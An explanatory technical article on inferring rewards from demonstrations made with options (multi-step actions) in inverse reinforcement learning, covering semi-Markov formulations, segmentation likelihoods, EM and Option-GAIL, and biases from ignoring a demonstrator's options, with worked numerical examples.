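# Options in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Inferring Rewards from Choices That Last Many Steps

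## What are options, and what does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes recorded behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. Engineers use IRL when demonstrating a task, such as driving, is easier than specifying a reward for it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe scientific uses, such as helping a psychologist learn what motivates a mouse.

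Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods usually assume that the demonstrator, the person or program whose behaviour the learner studies, makes a new choice at every time step. People rarely act that way. Someone crossing a city, for example, decides to take a taxi and then sits in it until it arrives. Reinforcement learning formalises such a course of action as an option. When the demonstrator chooses between options, it is less clear what a stretch of behaviour is evidence of, and "reward" can mean several different quantities.

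### Decisions, values and mistakes

Both the forward and the inverse problem are defined on a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of its return, the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of future rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third of the same reward now.

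A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its state value V(s) is the expected return from s onwards. Its action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes a first and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation links the two:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

An optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q. Real demonstrators make mistakes, so much of the inverse reinforcement learning literature assumes softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality. Under this assumption, the demonstrator picks action a with probability proportional to exp(κQ(s,a)). The higher the rationality parameter κ, the more often the demonstrator chooses the better action. With two actions that differ in value by 1, the demonstrator chooses the better one 50 per cent of the time at κ = 0, 73 per cent at κ = 1, and more than 99 per cent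 at κ = 5.

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two versions of this rule (they write β for κ). In one, Q is the value of acting optimally from the next step on. In the other, which they adopt, Q accounts for the demonstrator's future mistakes, so the values and the policy must be consistent with each other. More than one consistent pair can exist, though they report no problems from this in practice. They also cite an argument that softmax choice is more than a convenience, because an agent that starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding out which actions are good will choose this way.

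Softmax choice satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two alternatives depend only on their own values, whatever else is available. This causes trouble when the list of alternatives contains near-duplicates. If a taxi and a bus are equally good, each gets half the probability. If the bus is listed twice, as a red bus and a blue bus, the taxi's share drops to a third, although nothing of substance has changed. (Cundy and Filan mistakenly describe softmax choice as violating the principle.) The problem matters more with options because whoever models the demonstrator has to decide which ones to list, whereas the MDP already specifies the primitive actions, which are its single-step moves.

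### The inverse problem and three ways to pose it

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner tries to find the reward r from the rest of the MDP and a set of trajectories, which record the states the demonstrator visited and the actions it took. Many rewards fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal), so every method needs a way to compare candidate rewards.

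Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, puts a prior probability on each candidate reward and updates it on the demonstrations D: P(r|D) ∝ P(D|r) P(r). The likelihood P(D|r) is the product of the softmax probabilities of the choices in D, and to get it the learner has to solve the MDP for that candidate's Q values. The answer is a distribution over rewards, so ambiguity in the evidence stays visible as spread. The price is computation. In a five-by-five grid where up to five cells may be free to enter, Cundy and Filan count roughly 6.7 million possible rewards, and they sample from the posterior instead of enumerating it. (Their figure matches a count of ordered lists of cells. There are only 68,406 distinct sets, still a lot of MDPs to solve.)

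Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the distribution over behaviour that assumes the least beyond what the demonstrations show. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues proposed it in 2008, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as a single probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions. In a deterministic environment, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward. In a random environment, this version wrongly counts the environment's randomness as if it were the demonstrator's. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the result as a "bonus entropy" that draws the learned policy towards places where outcomes are most random. Ziebart later fixed this by using causal entropy, which conditions each action only on what the agent could know at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*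 (2022) splits the total entropy into a part from the state transitions and a part from the agent's choices, and includes only the second in the objective. The resulting policy is a softmax over "soft" Q values, which include the entropy of the agent's future choices along with its rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the same principle to models of very large populations of interacting agents, selecting the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's long-run statistics.

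Adversarial IRL avoids repeatedly solving MDPs by training a policy and a discriminator against each other. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) train the discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and give it the fixed form D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)). The learner knows its own policy π, so f is the only unknown. The learner repeatedly runs its current policy, updates the discriminator, and improves the policy using the signal log D − log(1 − D), which equals f(s,a) − log π(a|s). (The paper's background section reverses the sign of this difference, but its algorithm is correct.) When the policy matches the demonstrator's, D is 0.5 everywhere, but f still carries information about the reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning, a closely related method, doesn't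 impose this structure on its discriminator, so it ends with only an output of 0.5, which carries no information about the reward.

### What an option is

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the definition that the field still uses. An option ω has three parts:

- an initiation set I_ω, the states in which the option may start;
- a policy π_ω, which selects primitive actions while the option runs;
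- a termination function β_ω, which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching a given state.

Their example is opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination function ends the option once the door is open.

At each decision point, the agent picks an option ω according to a policy over options, μ. The option's policy, π_ω, selects an action, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The option ends there with probability β_ω(s′). Otherwise, π_ω selects another action and the process repeats. When the option ends, the agent uses μ to pick another. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, call this the call-and-return model, after the way one computer program calls another and waits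 for it to finish. A primitive action can be treated as an option that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose from a single set of short and long options.

An option whose policy and termination depend only on the current state cannot stop after, say, twenty steps, because that requires counting the steps. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow options that depend on everything that has happened since they began, and these are common in practice. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) keep the same triple but observe that many papers specify only the part they contribute and simplify the rest, for instance by letting every option start in any state or by ending it after a fixed number of steps.

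The most important consequence of this definition for the inverse problem is that behaviour produced by options is generally not Markov when seen as a sequence of primitive actions. Picking up an object and putting it down can both pass through the same intermediate state, with the arm extended and the hand on the object, but require opposite actions there. The next action depends on the option in progress as well as the state. A flat learner, which models the demonstrator as choosing a primitive action at every step, cannot represent this dependence.

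### Why choices among options form a semi-Markov process

The Markov property returns if one looks only at the decision points. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is an MDP whose actions may take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues prove that an MDP with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is an SMDP whose actions are the options. An SMDP needs states, actions, an expected discounted reward for each state-action pair, and a joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. Once ω has started in s, everything until it ends depends on the MDP's transition probabilities, π_ω and β_ω, none of which depends on what happened before ω started. So s and ω alone determine the expected reward and the joint distribution.

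The reward of this larger process is the option return, the expected discounted reward that the agent collects between starting ω in s and the option's end k steps later:

R(s,ω) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k].

The Bellman equation then becomes

Q(s,ω) = R(s,ω) + E[γ^k V(s′)],

where s′ is the state in which the option ends and V(s′) is the value of choosing by μ from there. The discount is γ^k and not γ because what follows lies k steps in the future.

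An option that lasts exactly three steps, with a reward of −1 at each step and γ = 0.9, has a discounted return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The value of the state where it ends is multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729, so if that state is worth 10, the option is worth −2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58. Working back through the three steps one at a time gives the same number. A learner that treated the option as one long action and discounted the final state's value only once would get −2.71 + 9 = 6.29, and would overrate long options whenever they end in a state with positive value.

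When an option's duration k is random, the definition of its value averages γ^k over the possible durations. Plugging the average duration into γ^k gives only an approximation. Suppose the option lasts two steps or four with equal probability. Its average length is still three, but the expected remaining discount is (0.81 + 0.6561)/2 ≈ 0.733 and the expected return is about −2.67, so its value is 4.66 instead of 4.58. The gap is small here but grows with the spread of durations.

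A demonstrator with options still chooses by softmax, starting option ω in state s with probability proportional to exp(κQ(s,ω)), but makes fewer choices. Over a trajectory of thirty steps, a flat demonstrator makes thirty decisions and one with options makes perhaps four.

The option set also limits what a demonstrator can achieve, so an agent can do the best its options allow and still fall well short of the best the MDP allows. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four rooms and options that lead from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. These options are enough to find an optimal plan when the goal is a doorway, but they can never fully solve the task if the goal is in the middle of a room and the agent has no primitive actions.

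All of this assumes call-and-return, meaning that the agent follows each option until it terminates. Klissarov and colleagues note that the SMDP description fails if agents interrupt options midway or blend several option policies to pick a single action. Interrupting is often sensible, as when a passenger gets out of a taxi stuck in traffic. Sutton and colleagues let the agent switch whenever choosing anew has a higher value than continuing with ω. In reinforcement learning, designers can build call-and-return into their own agent, but in IRL it is an empirical claim about how someone else behaves, and it may be wrong.

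### Whose options?

Papers that combine options with IRL address at least three different situations, and evidence from one does not automatically carry over to another.

Sometimes the demonstrator plans with options, and the learner has to account for this. Cundy and Filan model a demonstrator who chooses by softmax from a set of options that includes the primitive actions. The learner observes the states and actions but not which option was running. The options are part of a hypothesis about how people plan, so the inference suffers if people don't plan this way or if they use options other than the ones in the model.

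In other work, the learner acts with options, usually for engineering reasons. *oIRL* (2020) extends the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues to a policy over options, in the hope that breaking a task into smaller pieces will improve transfer to changed environments. If the demonstrations have no option labels, the learner's own policy over options supplies them. A good score for the resulting agent is evidence that the decomposition was useful to the learner, but only weak evidence that the demonstrator had such options.

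The expert and the learner may also both have options, but different ones. Cundy and Filan imagine a taxi driver who knows the way to a workplace one cell east of a landmark, and so reaches the landmark by driving to work first and then going west. If the learner has an option that leads straight to the landmark, it must work out whether the detour reflects something the driver values or only the routes the driver knows. *oIRL* assumes that the expert's trajectories contain the same number of options as the learner's, because its discriminator loss requires this. That is a much weaker condition than having the same options, and even the number is hard to verify when the expert's options are unobserved.

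### Three things called "the reward"

The other source of confusion is the word "reward", which can mean a step reward r(s,a) that applies whichever option is running, a separate option-wise reward r_ω(s,a) for each option, or the option return R(s,ω). Authors use different names and symbols for all three. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to write rewards for hierarchical agents, makes much the same distinctions as the 2025 survey in different notation.

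| Object | Attaches to | Klissarov and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward r(s,a) | one action in one state, under any option | environment reward, r(s,a) | flat reward, r_flat(s,a) |
| Option-wise reward r_ω(s,a) | one action in one state while ω runs | option reward, r^o(s,a) | low-level reward, r_L(s,o,a) |
| Option return R(s,ω) | a whole run of ω from s | option-level reward, r(s,o) | option-level reward, r_opt(s,o) |

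In the three-step example, the reward is −1 at each step and the option return is −2.71. Anyone who knows the option and the MDP can calculate the return from the step rewards. The step rewards cannot be recovered from the return, because a reward of −2.71 on the first step and 0 afterwards would give the same return.

An option-wise reward can score the same action in the same state differently depending on the option in progress. Turning left at a junction might be rewarded under "go to the office" and penalised under "go to the station". Klissarov and colleagues stress that this reward is distinct from the environment's, because it is internal to the option and part of the agent. Designers typically use it to train the option's policy, whereas IRL infers it from demonstrations. *oIRL* learns one such function per option, and *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019)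 likewise constructs "option-wise reward functions". Qian and colleagues prove that option-wise rewards, combined with a term for which option follows which, can express specifications that no flat reward can. This is useful to designers, but it also means that anyone inferring rewards from behaviour has more candidates to tell apart.

The notation in *oIRL* can be misleading because the paper uses R for a "discounted return" that continues through the options that follow. In the terms above, that is a value, Q, not an option return. For the three-step option, it would be 4.58, whereas R(s,ω) is −2.71.

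## How is a demonstration read when its choices lasted several steps?

A recorded demonstration contains states and actions, but usually not the options behind them. Suppose a taxi driver moves north three times and arrives at a landmark. The driver may have chosen the option "go to the landmark" once, or the primitive action "north" three times, and the recording would look the same. To infer the reward, a learner can add up the probabilities of every segmentation, meaning every way of dividing the trajectory into stretches and assigning each stretch to an option, so it doesn't have to decide which one happened.

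### The likelihood as a sum over segmentations

Under call-and-return, an option that reaches state s′ either continues or ends and gives way to a choice by μ, which may pick the same option again. So if ω was running just before, the probability that ω′ is running at s′ is

h(ω′|ω,s′) = (1 − β_ω(s′)) · 1[ω′ = ω] + β_ω(s′) μ(ω′|s′),

where 1[ω′ = ω] equals 1 if the two are the same option and 0 otherwise. *oIRL* combines this rule with the environment's own transitions to get the joint transition of state and option:

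P(s′,ω′|s,ω) = Σ_a π_ω(a|s) p(s′|s,a) h(ω′|ω,s′).

The pair of state and option is therefore Markov. Since the learner sees only part of the pair, the process is a version of a hidden Markov model, and the standard methods for those models apply.

For a trajectory of n steps, with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, the likelihood of a candidate reward r is

P(D|r) ∝ Σ [μ(ω₁|s₁) π_ω₁(a₁|s₁)] × [h(ω₂|ω₁,s₂) π_ω₂(a₂|s₂)] × …,

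with one bracket per step and the sum running over every assignment of options ω₁, ω₂, … to the steps. The proportionality sign hides the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same for every candidate reward. When the same option appears at two consecutive steps, it may have continued, or it may have ended and been chosen again. These are different segmentations, and h adds their probabilities together.

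The reward enters this formula through μ. Cundy and Filan treat each option as a skill that the demonstrator already has, so π_ω and β_ω are the same under every candidate reward. A different reward changes the values Q(s,ω) and, through the softmax rule, which options the demonstrator tends to start. The steps inside an option therefore provide evidence about the reward only by helping to show which option the demonstrator chose.

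### Computing the sum one step at a time

With K options there are Kⁿ assignments, but the learner never has to write them out. It can keep one number per option, F(ω), the probability of the actions recorded so far together with ω running at the current step. At the first step, F(ω) = μ(ω|s₁) π_ω(a₁|s₁). When the demonstrator reaches s′ and takes action a′, the learner needs the sum of F × h over all the options that might have been running before. Substituting the formula for h splits this sum in two. The "continue" part survives only for ω itself. The "ended" part is μ(ω|s′) multiplied by a total that is the same for every ω. So

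F′(ω) = π_ω(a′|s′) × [(1 − β_ω(s′)) F(ω) + μ(ω|s′) E], where E = Σ_ω β_ω(s′) F(ω).

In this forward recursion, the likelihood is the sum of F over all options after the last step. The learner computes E once per step and reuses it for every option, so the total work is proportional to n × K. Zhang and Paschalidis (2020), in *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM*, prove a version that also tracks whether an option has just ended. As written, it sums over pairs of options, which takes work proportional to n × K².

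In an invented example of the recursion, a walker starts in cell 0 of a row of three cells, numbered 0 to 2, and moves right, right and then left. The walker has two options. "Right-bound" (R) moves right 90 per cent of the time and left otherwise, and "left-bound" (L) does the reverse. Each option ends with probability 0.5 on reaching its end of the row (cell 2 for R, cell 0 for L) and with probability 0.1 in any other cell. Under candidate reward A the walker has no preference, so μ is 0.5 for each option in every cell.

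| Step | Cell and action | E | F(R) | F(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, right | none | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| 2 | 1, right | 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.387 | 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.007 |
| 3 | 2, left | 0.5 × 0.387 + 0.1 × 0.007 = 0.1942 | 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.387 + 0.5 × 0.1942) = 0.0291 | 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.007 + 0.5 × 0.1942) = 0.0931 |

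The likelihood of reward A is 0.0291 + 0.0931 ≈ 0.122. Summing over all eight assignments gives the same total. The assignment R, R, L contributes 71 per cent of it. Another 24 per cent comes from R, R, R, in which the walker was still right-bound at the end but stepped the wrong way.

Suppose that candidate reward B makes the middle cell attractive, so that the walker picks R with probability 0.8 in cell 0, L with probability 0.8 in cell 2, and either with equal probability in cell 1. The same calculation gives a likelihood of 0.264, which is 2.16 times the likelihood under the other candidate. A learner that started with equal probabilities for the two rewards should now give B a probability of 68 per cent.

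The likelihood shrinks towards zero as a recording gets longer, so programs usually rescale F at every step and keep track of the scaling. Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021) note the same difficulty in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*. The recursion also assumes that an option's behaviour depends only on the current state. An option with a timer, which Sutton and colleagues allow, breaks this assumption. The learner then has to keep a separate number for each step at which the option might have started, and the amount of computation rises to about n² × K.

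### Why listing every sequence costs so much more

Cundy and Filan compute the same kind of sum by listing the sequences of options that could have produced the trajectory. Their procedure goes through the trajectory's states in order. At each state, it finds every option that could have started there, reproduced the recorded actions for some number of steps, and ended. It then appends that option to every sequence of options that leads up to that state. Finally, the learner computes the softmax probability of each sequence and adds up the probabilities.

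The lists of possible option sequences grow quickly. Cundy and Filan estimate n^m sequences when there are m landmarks that options can reach from n other states, and they conclude that the computation their algorithm needs generally grows exponentially with the number of states. In their study of Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another, they dropped paths of more than 20 steps, which made up less than 0.3 per cent of the data, because of computational difficulties. They also considered deleting improbable sequences along the way, but note that this is safe only if the model of the demonstrator is very good.

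None of this is necessary for computing the likelihood. The probability of each option in a sequence depends on where the option starts and ends, and not on which options came before it. So the learner can replace the list at each state with a single number, the total probability of everything on the list. If L(i) is that number for position i in the trajectory, then

L(j) = Σ L(i) μ(ω|s_i) C_ω(i,j), summed over options ω and earlier positions i,

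where L is 1 at the start and C_ω(i,j) is the probability that ω, started at position i, reproduces the recorded actions up to j and ends there. Cundy and Filan's procedure already uses C, so the change is small. A 20-step trajectory has 210 pairs of start and end positions, and two options make 420 terms. If both options were random enough to produce any stretch of the recording, the full list would contain 2 × 3¹⁹, or about 2.3 billion, sequences. The sums are identical, and there is no longer any reason to prune.

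This version also handles options with timers, since C can depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Like Cundy and Filan's procedure as printed, it leaves out the case where the last option was still running when the recording stopped, but the forward recursion includes that case. The difference could matter when a learner guesses a player's target from the first few clicks, because the player may still be on the way to an intermediate page.

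It is less clear how much time the recursion would have saved Cundy and Filan. They report that the step that took by far the most computation in evaluating a Wikispeedia path was finding the values Q for each possible target page, which any method has to do. The recursion would therefore mainly have made short paths simpler to evaluate and allowed them to keep the long ones.

The recursion also does nothing about unknown option sets. It sums over segmentations for one given set, and a learner that doesn't know the set has to consider many. Adding a single option can change the value of every other option, because the demonstrator might use the new one later, so each combination of option set and reward needs its own solution of the MDP. The number of sets is enormous. The taxi problem that Cundy and Filan study has 500 states and six actions, which allows 6⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies (a number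 with 390 digits), and any collection of these could be an option set. (Cundy and Filan give the number of policies as the number of states to the power of the number of actions, which has the two the wrong way round and is far too small.)

To make the search manageable, they considered only options that drive to one of 16 chosen cells, with at most three options in a set. That leaves about 700 sets, and they sampled sets and rewards together. They say this approach will not scale to the roughly 150 options that best fitted the Wikispeedia players.

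### Expectation-maximisation

A common alternative is to fix the number of options in advance and learn what each one does from the demonstrations. The learner must infer both the options and which one was running at each step of the demonstrations, and either would be easy to work out given the other. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between the two until little changes. In the E-step, the learner uses its current model to infer which option was running at each step of the demonstrations. In the M-step, it refits the model to those inferred labels.

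The E-step needs the whole recording, because later actions are evidence about earlier options. In the walker example under reward A, the first two moves make it 98 per cent likely that the walker was right-bound at step 2. The final move to the left lowers this to 95 per cent by making it slightly more plausible that the walker had been left-bound all along and kept slipping. The learner therefore runs a second recursion backwards from the end of the trajectory and multiplies its results by those of the forward one. Zhang and Paschalidis found and corrected a mistake of this sort in an earlier EM method by Daniel and colleagues, which ignored the current option's influence on later states.

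The M-step then fits each part of the model to the relevant steps, weighted by these probabilities. The walker's last move, for example, counts 76 per cent towards L's policy and 24 per cent towards R's. The M-step fits the termination functions to the places where options probably ended, and μ to the options that probably started there. Giammarino and Paschalidis point out that the standard version has to process the entire data set in every round. Their version keeps a running table of statistics, updates it with each new state and action, and then discards that state and action.

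EM can settle on a model that is only locally the best. Zhang and Paschalidis prove that, under demanding conditions, their version gets arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's true parameters with high probability if the recording is long enough. The demonstrator must behave as the model assumes, the learner must know the number of options and the form of their policies, and the initial guess must already be fairly close. Each round must also shrink the error by a fixed factor, which is hard to verify in practice. They also had to alter the definition of an option slightly, by adding a small fixed chance that a running option is replaced by one drawn at random.

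Zhang and Paschalidis's numerical test has four states, two options and three unknown parameters. They ran EM on 50 recordings at each of three lengths, from 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The average error fell exponentially at first, and longer recordings gave better estimates. After about 300 rounds, the error rose slightly because some runs were converging to bad solutions, even though the problem was small, the starting guess was good and the model was correct by construction. They suggest stopping early.

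These EM methods fit μ directly to the data, so they recover a policy rather than a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a reward, so the M-step can instead search for one that would lead the demonstrator to start the options it probably started.

### Option-GAIL

*Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning* (Jing, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces Option-GAIL, the best-known combination of EM with adversarial training. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), whose discriminator takes only state-action pairs as input. Jing and colleagues argue that these pairs aren't enough with options, because different combinations of options can produce the same pairs. Their discriminator therefore takes the state, the action, the current option and the previous option. They prove that only one hierarchical policy produces any given distribution over these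 four variables.

Two assumptions simplify the model. Every option can start in every state, and an option that ends is always followed by a different one. The learner can then treat termination and selection as a single rule for choosing the next option given the state and the previous option, and any change of label marks a decision point. Jing and colleagues say that these assumptions usually hold in practice and do not make the model less expressive. The second assumption is reasonable for imitation, where it hardly matters whether the demonstrator continued an option or chose it again, but less so for inferring rewards, because choosing again is a decision and therefore evidence about the reward. It also rules out Cundy and Filan's demonstrator, who can choose the primitive action "north" three times in a row.

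Training alternates between two steps:

- In the E-step, the learner uses its own current policy to find the single most probable sequence of options for each demonstration. It does this with the Viterbi algorithm, which is the forward recursion with the sum replaced by a maximum. Jing and colleagues give its cost as n × K².
- In the M-step, the learner treats these labels as if they were the demonstrator's. It updates the discriminator, then improves both levels of its policy by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the reward signal.

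Jing and colleagues prove that the mismatch between learner and demonstrator never increases from one round to the next if the E-step draws labels from their full probability distribution and every M-step reduces the mismatch. Their implementation uses only the most probable sequence, so it doesn't meet the first condition. They report that training still converged and took less computation. In the walker example, however, Viterbi would return R, R, L and discard the other sequences, which together have 29 per cent of the probability.

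They tested the method on four simulated robot tasks, with four options each: walking with a one-legged robot (Hopper), walking with a two-legged robot (Walker2d), pushing an obstacle aside with a four-legged robot to enter a room (AntPush), and closing a microwave door with a robot arm. The comparison includes behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, and a hierarchical form of it based on Zhang and Paschalidis's EM. GAIL-HRL is a version of Option-GAIL whose discriminator receives only states and actions. The figures are rounded total rewards.

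| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | AntPush | Microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,656 | 5,006 | 117 | 150 |
| Behavioural cloning | 276 | 589 | 5 | 26 |
| GAIL | 535 | 2,788 | 55 | 39 |
| Hierarchical cloning (EM) | 971 | 3,094 | 89 | 90 |
| GAIL-HRL | 3,697 | 3,688 | 21 | 57 |
| Option-GAIL | 3,700 | 4,837 | 95 | 101 |

Option-GAIL has the highest score of any learner on all four tasks, but the benefit of showing options to the discriminator ranges from negligible on Hopper to very large on AntPush. On AntPush, GAIL-HRL did worse than plain GAIL, which contradicts Jing and colleagues' statement that all the hierarchical methods beat the flat ones. The scoring also favours the adversarial methods, because the table gives their best average reward at any point in training, whereas Jing and colleagues evaluated the two cloning methods once, after 100 passes through the data.

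In further tests, replacing the inferred labels with random ones lowered performance, as did hiding the previous option from the discriminator, or training the upper level first and then freezing it. On Hopper, two options were too few, but three to six worked about equally well, and the learner used only three even when it had more.

These results show that the inferred labels help the learner imitate, but not that they describe the demonstrator. The demonstrations for Hopper and Walker2d came from a policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no options, so there were no true labels to find. Jing and colleagues show that the options inferred for the demonstrator match those the learner uses when it acts, but the learner's policy produces both, so the match is evidence only of consistency. Like GAIL, Option-GAIL also doesn't recover a reward.

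In *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022) raise a different objection, that Option-GAIL may collapse into a single policy for the whole task, especially without labelled demonstrations. This could happen if one option explains most of the data early on. The E-step would then assign it most of the steps, the M-step would train it on them, and it would explain even more in the next round. Jing and colleagues' Hopper results show that collapse isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues guard against it by adding a term to the objective that favours options an observer could identify from the trajectory so far. They keep EM for unlabelled demonstrations, but build on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which does produce a reward.

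### When someone supplies the labels

If the recording includes the option at each step and marks where options ended, only one segmentation is possible. The sum then has a single term and no E-step is needed, so Option-GAIL is left with only its adversarial M-step. The learner can fit each option's policy to the stretches where that option was active and infer the reward from the choices at the decision points.

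Labels also strengthen the evidence. If an observer had recorded R, R, L for the walker, reward B would be 2.56 times as likely as reward A, compared with 2.16 times without the labels. A learner that keeps only the Viterbi sequence treats guessed labels as observed ones, so it would also compute 2.56 and overstate the evidence for B.

A demonstration can also be partly labelled. *OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break one successful robot demonstration into an ordered list of options, such as the stages of picking up an object and placing it. Because the order is fixed, there is no μ to learn. Only the boundaries remain uncertain, and there are just 3,654 ways to divide 30 steps among four options in a known order. The robot learns where to put the boundaries, and how to adjust each movement to new object positions, by trial and error with a reward for completing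 the task. On 15 simulated manipulation tasks, learning the boundaries alone raised the average success rate from 67.3 to 89.7 per cent, and learning the adjustments as well raised it to 92.7 per cent. Because the method takes the reward as given, it looks for the boundaries that work best for the robot, which may not be where the demonstrator made a decision.

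## What does a learner get wrong if it ignores the demonstrator's options?

A learner could avoid summing over segmentations by treating every step as a separate choice. How badly this distorts the inferred reward depends on what the demonstrator was actually choosing between.

### One trip past a landmark

In an invented example, a commuter can walk to the office by a two-step route or by a four-step route that passes a landmark. Each step adds −1 to the total reward, there is no discounting, and κ = 1. The routes split at one fork, and neither branches again. An observer sees the commuter take the long route and wants to know whether the commuter likes the landmark.

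A flat learner compares the two routes. If the landmark is worth nothing, the long route is worth −4 and the short one −2, so the softmax probability of the long route is e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.119. If the landmark is worth 3, the long route is worth −1 and its probability is 0.731. The commuter is therefore about 6.1 times as likely to take the long route if they like the landmark, and each trip by that route multiplies the odds that they like it by 6.1. A learner that started with odds of 1 to 100 that the commuter likes the landmark would reach odds of 87 to 1 after five trips.

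Now suppose that the commuter knows only the long route and each morning chooses between taking it and staying at home, which is worth −10. The commuter makes the trip with probability 0.9975 if the landmark is worth nothing and 0.9999 if it is worth 3, so each trip should multiply the odds that the landmark is worth 3 by only 1.002. This commuter would have to walk to work about 770 times to provide as much evidence as the flat learner takes from a single trip.

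The flat learner may have the penalty for walking and the value of κ exactly right, but it wrongly assumes that the commuter considered the short route and rejected it. More trips don't correct this error, because the learner makes the same assumption about each of them.

A flat learner can also count one decision several times. A commuter who sets out on a familiar route and follows it to the end decides only once. But if the long route passed three junctions, and the same two probabilities applied at each, the learner would multiply the odds by 6.1³, or about 231, after a single trip.

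### Counting the same route twice

A learner that ignores options can make mistakes even when the commuter knows both routes. Suppose the commuter has walked the long route so often that it has become an option, "the usual way". Cundy and Filan's model also includes the primitive actions in the option set, so the commuter now has three choices at the fork: step into the short street, step into the long street, or start the usual way. The last two lead to the same walk, and each is worth −4. Softmax choice counts them separately, which doubles the odds of the long route and raises its probability from 0.119 to 0.213.

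A flat learner that knows κ sees more detours than its model predicts and can explain them only through the reward. A landmark reward of x multiplies the odds of the detour by exp(κx), so the learner infers x = ln 2/κ, which is 0.69 at κ = 1, even though the commuter has no such liking for the landmark. This spurious reward grows as the demonstrator becomes less rational. At κ = 0.4 it is 1.73, which is larger than the penalty for a step. If there were n ways to start the same walk, the spurious reward would be ln n/κ.

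The doubling follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle behind the red bus and blue bus example. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that softmax choice satisfies this principle because it follows a more general rule, Luce's choice axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives softmax choice from the principle together with other axioms, and lists "redundant or hierarchically structured actions" as cases where the principle fails.

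As a remedy, Pitis describes the nested logit model from economics. It groups similar actions into nests, and the demonstrator chooses a nest and then an action within it, with a separate rationality parameter for each stage. If the two versions of the commuter's long route form one nest, the extra copy multiplies the odds of taking that route by 2^(κ/κ′), where κ applies between nests and κ′ within this one. When the two parameters are equal, the factor is 2, as before. When κ′ is three times κ, the factor falls to 1.26, and when κ′ is very large, the copy makes almost no difference.

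In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people count duplicates by showing routes around an obstacle to 80 people recruited online. With one good route on each side, 47.5 per cent of those who took one of the two went left. A separate group saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first. Softmax choice predicts that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent. The observed share was 41 per cent, much closer to the 47.5 per cent predicted by a model that treats similar routes almost as one.

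The version with extra routes counted only 37 people's choices, and they picked from drawings on a screen, so the experiment doesn't directly compare a habit with the same walk taken step by step. But if people treat the two as one alternative, a learner using Cundy and Filan's option set makes the opposite mistake from the flat learner. It predicts too many detours and underestimates the commuter's liking for the landmark by ln 2/κ.

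### Alternatives the demonstrator never considered

The commuter who knows only one route is an example of choice-set misspecification, a term from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021). The choice set is the set of options the demonstrator chose from. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

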